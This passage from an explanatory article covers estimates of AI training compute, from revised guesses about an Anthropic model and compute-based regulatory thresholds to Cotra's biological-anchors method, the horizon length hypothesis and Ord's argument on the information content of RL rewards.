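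The total falls by a factor of 4.2. Shrinking the model contributes a factor of 2.1, because the ratio of 650 to 450 is about 1.44 and the formula squares it. Halving the number of tokens per parameter contributes the other factor of 2. Neither change would have been enough alone. A model with 450 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter would still have taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Estimating a model's size from its price requires an assumption about utilisation. Nesov assumed that Anthropic's chips were busy 60 to 70 per cent of the time when answering customers. If the figure is only 40 per cent, each operation costs Anthropic more, so the same price and margin imply fewer operations per token and therefore a smaller model.

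The estimated number of operations fell by three quarters, but the hardware estimate fell only by half because the revised estimate assumes 16-bit rather than 8-bit training. An H100 performs 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones, so a quarter as many operations take half the chip time. Nesov had expected Anthropic to train in 8-bit because the speed advantage of that format is much larger on Nvidia's coming Rubin chips than on older chips.

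All of this is still guesswork, as Nesov says. The revision is not independent evidence that Anthropic's statement is true, because Nesov chose the new inputs after learning where the answer had to lie. The disclosure constrains the total compute but barely constrains the individual inputs. A model with 318 billion active parameters and the old 120 tokens per parameter gives the same total, and so does one with the old 650 billion active parameters and 29 tokens per parameter.

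Nesov's figure covers only pretraining, whereas Anthropic's ceiling covers both pretraining and RL. If pretraining took 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP remains for RL, about 37 per cent of the pretraining compute. That is possible, but if RL used more, the model would have to be even smaller or trained on less data.

Nesov also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing base models instead of training a new one for each release. If so, a later version has been trained on far more text for its size than an early one, and no single ratio of tokens to parameters fits the whole series. The same reasoning led Nesov to lower the guess for another model, whose pretraining Anthropic postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

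### Whether the errors lean one way

Anthropic had corrected outsiders before, always downward. In January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to rumours that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost billions of dollars by putting the cost at "a few $10M's". He also denied that Anthropic had used a larger, unreleased model to write Sonnet's training data. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $1 billion would buy 7 × 10^26 FLOP and $30 million would buy 2 × 10^25.

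The next correction concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 2 March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note that a writer had added to an essay about the model. Anthropic had told the writer that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From this, Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. By that central estimate, an assumption of 10^26 was about three times too high. This correction was more useful than the one in December 2026 because it named a model and gave a rough cost.

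There are good reasons to expect these estimates to be too high. Extrapolating from the growth of the largest training runs gives an overestimate when a developer improves its models by means other than larger training runs, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did with GPT-5. Estimates based on test scores can also be too high, because they attribute gains from better methods to compute. When Epoch AI tested the test-score method, five of the seven published estimates were too high. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, in which case curves based on other companies' models would fit Claude particularly badly.

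The evidence for a general bias is still limited. All three corrections come from one company, and a developer has more reason to correct overestimates of its spending than underestimates. The clearest underestimate involves GPT-4.5. Epoch AI first inferred 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from its test scores, about half the low end of the range that the cluster and dates imply. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI used a round figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same rates as above. The estimate from test scores was too low because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute.

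The disclosure also doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's published figures for Claude. The highest of these is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, outside the period the disclosure covers. Epoch AI labelled that figure "Speculative" and thought 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP probable. The upper half of that range now looks less likely if stronger models in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, though a later model can be smaller than an earlier one. Epoch AI had no known reply to the disclosure by 5 December, the day after it appeared. Nesov's reply was among the first from anyone who makes such estimates.

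A bias shared across compute estimates would also distort forecasts of how many models a law will cover. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If every estimate behind these forecasts were four times too high, and compute grew 4.6-fold a year, the number of models would reach the projected counts about eleven months late. A bias only in the estimates for Anthropic's models would distort the forecasts much less.

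### What McCandlish concluded about thresholds

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish argued that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people had expected, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP had already left one incident, involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, outside the rules.

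Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors and considers that reasonable. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, not just the size of single training runs, while still treating compute as an important resource.

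Some proposals for international agreements would have governments monitor every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would also publish algorithmic advances, on the theory that nobody could exploit them on unmonitored hardware. On LessWrong, backslashN worried that if frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller and less visible clusters may be enough to train a dangerous one. Nesov answered that this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

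Lowering the legal threshold to 10^25 FLOP would make outside estimates of the largest models more useful. Nesov's two figures for Opus, 3.0 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^25, fall on opposite sides of California's threshold, but both are far above 10^25, so a fourfold error would no longer change the model's legal status. The doubtful cases would be smaller models. When Epoch AI compiled its list in 2025, it had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and it named another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

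## Estimating the compute needed to learn a new task

Developers who disclose little about a training run still leave evidence of it, such as a price list or an electricity bill, but no such evidence exists for a system that nobody has built. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, wanted to know when "transformative AI" (TAI) might arrive. Because no such system existed to measure, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) starts from the human brain, which shows that some physical system can learn the tasks in question.

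In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. To make this calculable, she asked how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it were put to work. A separate part of her report forecasts when a developer could afford that much compute. That forecast underestimated how fast the available compute would grow, according to a comparison described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later article on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

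### The formula

Cotra made six estimates of the training compute, and four of them use this formula:

**training compute = F × H × K × P^a**

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Cotra's central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Computation the model does per subjective second | FLOP per subjective second | 10^16 |
| H | Effective horizon length | Subjective seconds per sample | None (1 to 10^9 considered) |
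| P | Number of parameters | A plain count | 3 × 10^14 |
| K and a | Constants that turn the number of parameters into a number of samples | K × P^a is in samples | K = 1,700, a = about 0.8 |

Multiplying FLOP per subjective second by subjective seconds per sample gives FLOP per sample. Multiplying that by the number of samples gives the total FLOP.

The usual formula for language models also multiplies the operations per token by the number of tokens. For a documented model, the developer supplies both figures. Cotra had to derive the number of samples from the size of a hypothetical model, and then decide how long each sample would be. Her formula omits the backward pass. Including it would roughly triple the result, but a factor of three hardly matters when the answers differ by many orders of magnitude.

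### The size of the model

A subjective second is the amount of model processing that corresponds to one second of human work. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the method, repeats Cotra's example of reading. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. The unit doesn't depend on clock time. If a model performed 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as the brain and also read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it would use about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does.

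To set F, Cotra began with a study of the brain's computing power by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. As she explained to Filan, the central estimate assumes about 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each firing about once a second and doing the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time. That comes to about 10^15 FLOP per second. The figure leaves out whatever happens inside the neurons themselves, but there are about 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do 1,000 times as much work as a synapse to double the total. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay about Cotra's report, gives Carlsmith's range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

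Cotra then made two adjustments. A transformative model would not need every human ability, which she thought might reduce the computation required by a factor of ten. But human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes), and she estimated that this would increase it by a couple of orders of magnitude. Together, the adjustments give a model that does ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

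Cotra estimated the number of parameters from the compute that existing networks use, which is typically between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. A model working at human pace would need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. She based this range on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react (a quarter of a second for most people, about a tenth for fighter pilots). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

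Because P depends on F, an error about the brain's computation affects both F and the number of samples. If the brain did ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, F would be ten times higher and the number of samples 6.3 times higher (10^0.8), so the estimate would rise 63-fold. A wrong guess about the size of a secret model compounds in a similar way.

The constants K and a come from theory and past training runs, and researchers have since disputed the exponent. With Cotra's values, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or about two per parameter.

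### Effective horizon length

Training depends on finding out which small changes to a model help. Cotra's definition of effective horizon length, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon*, builds on this idea. It is the average amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a model must process before we can be reasonably sure whether a small change to its parameters (a "perturbation") has made it better or worse.

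Next-word prediction has about the shortest possible horizon because the feedback is immediate. If the task is to read a sentence and judge whether it is true, Epoch AI suggests that the horizon might be the length of the sentence. Alexander contrasts a slot machine, which pays out within a second, with starting a company, where it may take ten years to learn whether the decision was good.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. A customer service call lasts several minutes, but Cotra expected a model to learn the job with a horizon well below that. Much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where feedback comes with almost every word, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a guide to Cotra's method for general readers, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has had a million tries at writing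 a good next sentence. It may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step, even though nobody graded it on a complete one.

Cotra also cites OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes by her figures, but the bot learned to beat strong human players with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy, so it never had to master the slowest part of the game.

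Most tasks combine skills that take different lengths of time to test, and the effective horizon is an average over all of them. Cotra illustrates this with an artificial task. A simulated body has to learn to control its many joints, with feedback at every time step, and also has to discover that moving left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If N samples go towards learning to move and M towards learning which way to go, the average horizon is:

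**(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)**

The average is about two steps if one sample in 10,000 goes towards learning the direction, and about 101 steps if one in 100 does. It depends mostly on the rare long samples, and the number of these a model will need can't be predicted from a description of the task.

Readers of the draft found the concept confusing, and one could not tell what unit it had. "How much data" suggests a quantity of information, such as a number of tokens, but Cotra's unit is the subjective second, and the formula requires subjective seconds per sample. The three are consistent if data is converted into time at the speed a person would process it. For someone who reads 3.5 words a second, feedback after 350 words means a horizon of 100 subjective seconds. The same reader objected that this conversion is an assumption. It works well for reading but is harder to apply to tasks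 that people do not perform at a standard pace.

The definition of the horizon is awkward, but because it mentions perturbations, it correctly handles cases where the horizon differs from the length of one training example. The two are the same when each example gives one piece of feedback on the model. A page of text gives hundreds, one for each word, so the length of the page would greatly overstate the horizon.

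Noise can also be confused with the horizon. Feedback can mislead because results vary by chance, but a developer can average out that variation by running many examples in parallel. Extra chips do not help in the same way with a long task, because its steps have to happen one after another before any feedback arrives. Cotra separated noise from the horizon so that she could set the horizon by judgement and extrapolate the effect of noise from existing models. Her definition includes the phrase "a given level of confidence", which blurs the distinction because noisier feedback also takes more data to interpret.

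### A worked example

If F is 10^16 and the model needs 10^14 samples, a little below Cotra's central figure, the total depends only on the horizon.

| Horizon (subjective seconds) | In everyday units | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 10^30 FLOP |
| 10^5 | 28 hours | 10^35 FLOP |
| 10^8 | 3.2 years | 10^38 FLOP |

The model is the same size in every row and receives the same number of pieces of feedback, but it has to work longer for each piece. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100 million, which is far larger than any of the errors in estimating real training runs.

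Cotra divided the horizons into short, medium and long ranges and published a median compute estimate for each. The next table compares her medians with the results of using the round numbers and the middle of each range. It also shows the result of directly multiplying her central values for F, K, P and a.

| Middle of the range | Round-number example | Cotra's central inputs, multiplied | Cotra's published median |
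|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds (short) | 3.2 × 10^31 | 2.1 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| 8.8 hours (medium) | 3.2 × 10^34 | 2.1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 1 year (long) | 3.2 × 10^37 | 2.1 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

The round numbers give results within about a factor of three of all three medians. Results from Cotra's central inputs are further off for the short and medium ranges, because she calculated the medians by combining a spread of possible values for each input instead of multiplying the central values. Some of those spreads include very low values. In a reply to a reader, she said that they allowed for models far smaller than the brain and for an exponent as low as 0.25.

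That does not fully explain the gap between the last two columns, which shrinks from a factor of about 20 to two as the horizon grows. Summaries of the report also disagree on the medians. Epoch AI gives 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones, while Alexander gives 10^30 and 10^36. Any difference of less than a factor of ten means little. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, that her numbers were "very much in flux".

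Cotra also applied the formula to a more modest task, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she used a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would need to be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would then take about 6.5 × 10^10 samples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her printed calculation uses 10^11 instead of the number of parameters, but only 3 billion gives the total she states.) At her 2020 price of one dollar per 10^17 FLOP, the training would have cost $200 million. She thought this cost might be why nobody had trained such a model.

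### The six anchors

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she treated the three ranges as separate hypotheses. She added three more that derive the amount of training from biology in other ways, and called all six "biological anchors". Each weight in the table is her probability that the minimum compute needed to train a transformative model would be close to that anchor's estimate.

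| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human childhood and early adulthood, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Feedback every 1 to 32 years, but with far fewer parameters to train | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
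| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors use the same model and constants, and differ only in the horizon length, H. Short horizons would be enough only if a model could become transformative without practising long tasks, or could learn long tasks from short ones. Cotra found this plausible, and several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the compute used in training.

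The case for long horizons is based on how efficiently people learn. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person, and that evolution probably gave people this ability by selecting good learners over many generations. Telling which of two similar models learns better might therefore take about as long as an animal generation, which is months or years. She gave most weight to medium horizons because she expected researchers to find ways of shortening this time by two or three orders of magnitude. Her stated median of one year for long horizons requires the range to start at about 12 days, so the 8.8 hours given in her text is evidently a slip.

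The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and the brain-sized computation but cuts the number of parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The thinking is that evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they produce. Taken literally, this would require a network that does about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, while Cotra's range for ordinary networks stops at 1,000. She doubted that anyone could design such a network soon. She was more sympathetic to a looser reading, in which the genome indicates how many long-horizon samples an ordinary network might need.

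Her video-game example is evidence against even that reading. Mouse genomes are about the same size as ours, so a mouse-like learner would also need only about 750 million samples. If each sample lasted an hour, training would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, but nobody had produced such a model. Alexander objected that genome size is a poor guide to ability, since the Japanese canopy plant has a genome 50 times larger than a human's.

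Two anchors are based directly on biological computation instead of the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and got 10^24 FLOP. That is only ten times her figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. She raised the total by a factor of about 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. Machines already needed far more experience than people, since a person would take about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with abilities that a model would have to learn, such as a feel for faces or for the structure of language.

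Even at the raised figure of 10^27 FLOP, training would have cost only about $10 billion in 2020. Cotra thought that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or would at least be making far more money from AI. She used the same argument to adjust the low end of all six distributions. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, about the amount used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10^28 FLOP.

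The evolution anchor is the crudest calculation of the six. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that at any moment about 10^21 of them were alive, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, doing about 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP. By her figures, the world's nematodes together do about as much computation as all seven billion human brains, so treating every ancestor as a worm is less unreasonable than it may seem.

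Evolution was also wasteful, because populations were far larger than the search for intelligence required and selection was a noisy test of which animals were fitter. Cotra did not lower her estimate to account for this, partly to allow for computation she might have missed, so the anchor works better as a rough ceiling than as a best guess. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of the figure and makes an alternative estimate from thermodynamics.

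### Combining the anchors

Cotra took a weighted average of the six distributions. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35 per cent of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor has another 30 per cent, so the median of the combined distribution is near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 2020 prices, that much compute would have cost about 300 quadrillion dollars. Cotra told Filan that the full distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should have been very uncertain before her report came out and should still be very uncertain after reading it.

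David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, thought that averaging was the wrong way to combine the anchors. All six are supposed to measure the same quantity, but their estimates conflict. Someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity would normally multiply the distributions and rescale the result, which favours values that are plausible under all the measurements.

Averaging and multiplying can give very different results. Suppose two equally uncertain bell curves on a logarithmic scale are centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. Averaging them keeps both humps. Multiplying them produces a single hump at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is narrower than either original and may lie where both had little probability. Roodman found this result odd too, and did not insist on multiplying. He wanted Cotra to ask what could reconcile such different answers, and then to build a single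 model from whatever held up.

Several readers of the review disagreed. They argued that the anchors are competing accounts of what the first transformative system will need. If there is a 20 per cent chance that short horizons will be enough and a 15 per cent chance that only long ones will, a forecaster should average the two cases, because they cannot both be true. Multiplying would make sense for two measurements of the same thing, such as readings from two thermometers in one room, which should agree.

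The readers are right about the neural-network anchors. Roodman has a better case against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which are not really alternatives because a human brain needed both evolution to design it and a childhood to train it. The model Roodman preferred has these two levels. At the lower level, a single network trains or a single animal grows up. At the upper level, researchers or natural selection try out designs, and each trial requires a complete run of the lower level. Total compute is the compute used in one run multiplied by the number of designs tried.

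This replaces the gap of 17 orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP with the narrower question of how many full-scale attempts researchers would need. Another commentator, working from a similar analogy, guessed 10 to 100 attempts. That would put the total only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, which Cotra had weighted at 5 per cent.

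## Choosing a value for the horizon length

However a forecaster combines Cotra's anchors, four of the six need a value for the effective horizon length, and nobody has measured one for a transformative task. Her formula also assumes that compute rises in step with the horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines that assumption. According to the hypothesis, the compute a model of a given size needs to learn a task is proportional to the length of the feedback loops involved in learning it:

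**compute ∝ H × P^b**

H is the horizon length, P is the number of parameters, and the exponent b is the same for all tasks. In Cotra's version, b is about 1.8 because the number of samples grows with P^0.8 and the computation per subjective second grows in proportion to P.

A person balancing a pole sees within a second whether a movement helped, while a person running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was right. According to the post, these delays differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. If the hypothesis is right, a model of the same size would need up to 100 million times as much compute to learn to run the company as to learn to balance the pole. At the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, the compute used in the largest training runs would take about 12 years to grow by that much.

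### Why long feedback loops should cost more

Suppose a model takes 100 actions and then receives a single score, which only one of the actions affected. A simple RL update makes all 100 actions more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad, so the changes to the other 99 are noise. This noise cancels over many attempts, but its variance grows with the number of actions, so a task with 1,000 actions needs about ten times as many attempts to give an equally clear signal. This is the main reason given in the post for expecting longer tasks to need proportionally more samples.

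Whether compute then grows in proportion depends on what counts as a sample. If a sample is one action, ten times as many samples means ten times the compute, as the hypothesis states. If a sample is a whole attempt, as in the example above, the model needs ten times as many attempts and each is ten times as long, so compute rises a hundredfold. Attention further increases the compute needed for long attempts. *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a paper on training models to reason at length, calculates that the compute needed to generate very long attempts grows with the square of their length.

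The compute needed can rise faster still if the model rarely succeeds. If each step goes right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, an attempt of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. For tasks that give a reward only at the end, *h1* (2025) concludes that training directly at full length is exponentially inefficient. Theory therefore gives good reason to think that longer loops need more compute, but it is mostly for convenience that compute is assumed to rise in strict proportion to loop length.

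### How much a model can learn from one reward

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford makes a related argument by counting bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pretraining text. It learns less from each token as it gets better at predicting the next one, and Ord puts the figure at about three bits for most of the run.

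In RL with a pass-or-fail score, each attempt gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. DeepSeek's R1 model generated about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and an updated version generated about 23,000, so Ord assumes at least 10,000. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, he guesses that OpenAI's o3 generated about a million tokens.

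| Training | Tokens per piece of feedback | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | Up to 16 bits |
| Pretraining, most of the run | 1 | About 3 bits |
| RL on competition mathematics | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| RL on 1.5-hour software tasks | About 1,000,000 | Less than 0.000001 bits |

By these figures, a token of pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of RL on mathematics, and about three million times as much as one on the software tasks. Ord summarizes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If learning a task always took the same number of bits, the horizon length hypothesis would follow, since ten times as many tokens between rewards would require ten times as much compute.

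One bit per attempt is also the maximum, reached only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1 or 99 per cent, an attempt gives only 0.08 bits on average. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem just by training on short tasks that the model already does well.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper bounds. A score that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value. Whether a program works always matters to someone who wants it, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

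The difference in value may weaken the argument more than Ord allows. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative blog post by someone who at first agreed with him, points out that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect in a few hundred to a few thousand updates. Sometimes ten updates bring a large gain, which never happens in pretraining. Its explanation is that most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with any particular task, while every bit of reward concerns the task itself. As evidence, it notes that training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than RL, even though it supplies far more bits from much the same data.

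On this account, RL works quickly because the model has little left to learn. RL could not teach a model language from scratch, and it fails if the model never succeeds, so developers first train the model on text that resembles the behaviour they want. The number of long samples needed may then depend more on how close the pretrained model is to the skill than on how many parameters it has, and Cotra's formula has no term for that closeness.

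Ord suggests instead that RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Go agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If he is right, a model might learn one long task from few rewards, but a transformative model would need to learn many long tasks, and each may require its own training compute.

Epoch AI has replied to a separate claim by Ord. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that developers must raise RL compute 10,000-fold to get the same gain as from raising inference compute (what a finished model uses to answer) 100-fold. He based this mainly on two of OpenAI's charts for its o1 model. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

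Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data are thin, since the charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. RL has also probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In one study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with compute under an improved RL method as under a standard one, though at much smaller scale. These are good reasons to distrust the factor of 10,000, but they don't change the number of bits per token, because a pass-or-fail score still carries only one bit even if a better algorithm wastes less of it.

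### Short loops inside long tasks

The hypothesis may hold for a model that learns a single task from scratch, but a developer training a model to run a company would start with a pretrained model, which already knows a great deal about companies, and would probably use a curriculum that leaves the longest attempts until last. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes such a curriculum for agents that do online research. Training starts with a small allowance of tool calls and works up to 75 turns, because an agent early in training mostly uses the full allowance to prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

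Developers can also add feedback in the middle of a task. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) presents a method that grades each part of an attempt separately and retries a failed attempt from partway through. People get intermediate feedback too. Someone learning to run a company finds out within minutes whether an explanation confused the staff, and within weeks whether a new price put customers off. An estimator who used a horizon of several years for the whole job would ignore this feedback and overestimate the compute.

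How much these methods save is uncertain. In *h1*'s experiments, models trained mostly on short examples could still do well on long ones, but they needed more compute overall. Some skills may also have no useful short version. RL is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

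### Whether to lean towards short horizons

The Epoch AI researcher tentatively concluded that forecasters can't in practice use the hypothesis to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Theory mildly favours the hypothesis, and the experiments are inconclusive. The larger obstacles are that horizons are hard to measure and that nobody knows how much transfer and curricula would reduce the compute needed.

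Measuring a horizon length would require training many models on the task and fitting a scaling law to the results. The researcher notes that even OpenAI made mistakes in such experiments. Probably only a handful of organisations could do them accurately, and only for training methods that already exist. Estimating the horizon length by reasoning about the task takes far fewer resources but probably gives too high a value, because nobody knows how to divide a long task into shorter ones or how much weight to give each.

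In the comments on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a reader asked whether the real problem was uncertainty about how much data a larger model needs. The researcher replied that the horizon would be hard to estimate even if that were settled. The researcher recommended keeping Cotra's broad spread of short, medium and long horizons, but perhaps leaning towards the short ones, because researchers have so far often managed to turn long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems. Examples include language-model pretraining and expert iteration, in which a model uses extra computation to find better answers and then learns to imitate them. The reader found it plausible that long tasks need less data than the formula implies, and said this was a big part of why they expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did.

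This advice gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size, which has a large effect on the compute estimate. With Cotra's weights for short, medium and long horizons (20, 30 and 15 per cent), the average horizon on a logarithmic scale is about five hours. Weights of 40, 20 and 5 per cent are also defensible, and they would lower the average to about 13 minutes and cut the corresponding compute by a factor of 24.

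### One horizon or several phases

An estimator also has to decide what the horizon describes. The simplest choice is to apply the horizon of the finished task to the whole training run. The alternative is to split the run into phases, give each its own horizon (H) and number of samples (n), and add up the compute:

**compute = F × (H₁ × n₁ + H₂ × n₂ + …)**

An Epoch AI researcher suggested training in phases, with longer horizons in later phases, but had not tested the idea. Language models already fit this pattern, since pretraining has a horizon of one token and later training on people's ratings of whole answers arguably has a longer one.

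In the earlier worked example, 10^14 samples at a horizon of 28 hours (10^5 seconds) came to 10^35 FLOP. Suppose instead that the same model gets its 10^14 samples at a horizon of one second, and then another 10^9 samples at the full 28 hours:

- Short phase: 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^30 FLOP
- Long phase: 10^16 × 10^5 × 10^9 = 10^30 FLOP

The total is 2 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 50,000 times lower. The next table keeps the short phase the same and varies the number of long samples.

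| Long samples | Long phase, FLOP | Both phases, FLOP | Reduction from 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^34 | 1.0 × 10^34 | 10× |
| 10^11 | 10^32 | 1.0 × 10^32 | 990× |
| 10^9 | 10^30 | 2.0 × 10^30 | 50,000× |
| 10^7 | 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 99,000× |

The reduction can't exceed a factor of 100,000, because the short phase alone takes 10^30 FLOP. The long horizon is 100,000 times the short one, so the long phase takes less compute than the short phase only if there are more than 100,000 short samples for every long one.

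Cotra's single average horizon would give the same totals if it were set to about two seconds for the case with 10^9 long samples. Estimating each training phase separately is still better, because developers can at least measure how many long attempts a pretrained model needs on the tasks they train today.

The long phase could need few samples. If 1,000 updates with 1,000 attempts each were enough, it would use a million samples and take 10^27 FLOP, a thousandth of the short phase's compute. But by Ord's ceiling, a million pass-or-fail attempts provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, to a model that may have hundreds of trillions of parameters. That may be plenty for improving a skill the model already has, but it seems very little for teaching a skill it didn't learn in the short phase.

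### METR's "time horizon" is a different quantity

METR's widely quoted "time horizon" for AI models is easy to confuse with horizon length because both use human time as a unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. It does not measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

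To find a model's time horizon, METR has it attempt about 230 tasks several times each and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve, which METR sets out in an analysis of the measure's uncertainties and which simplifies to:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

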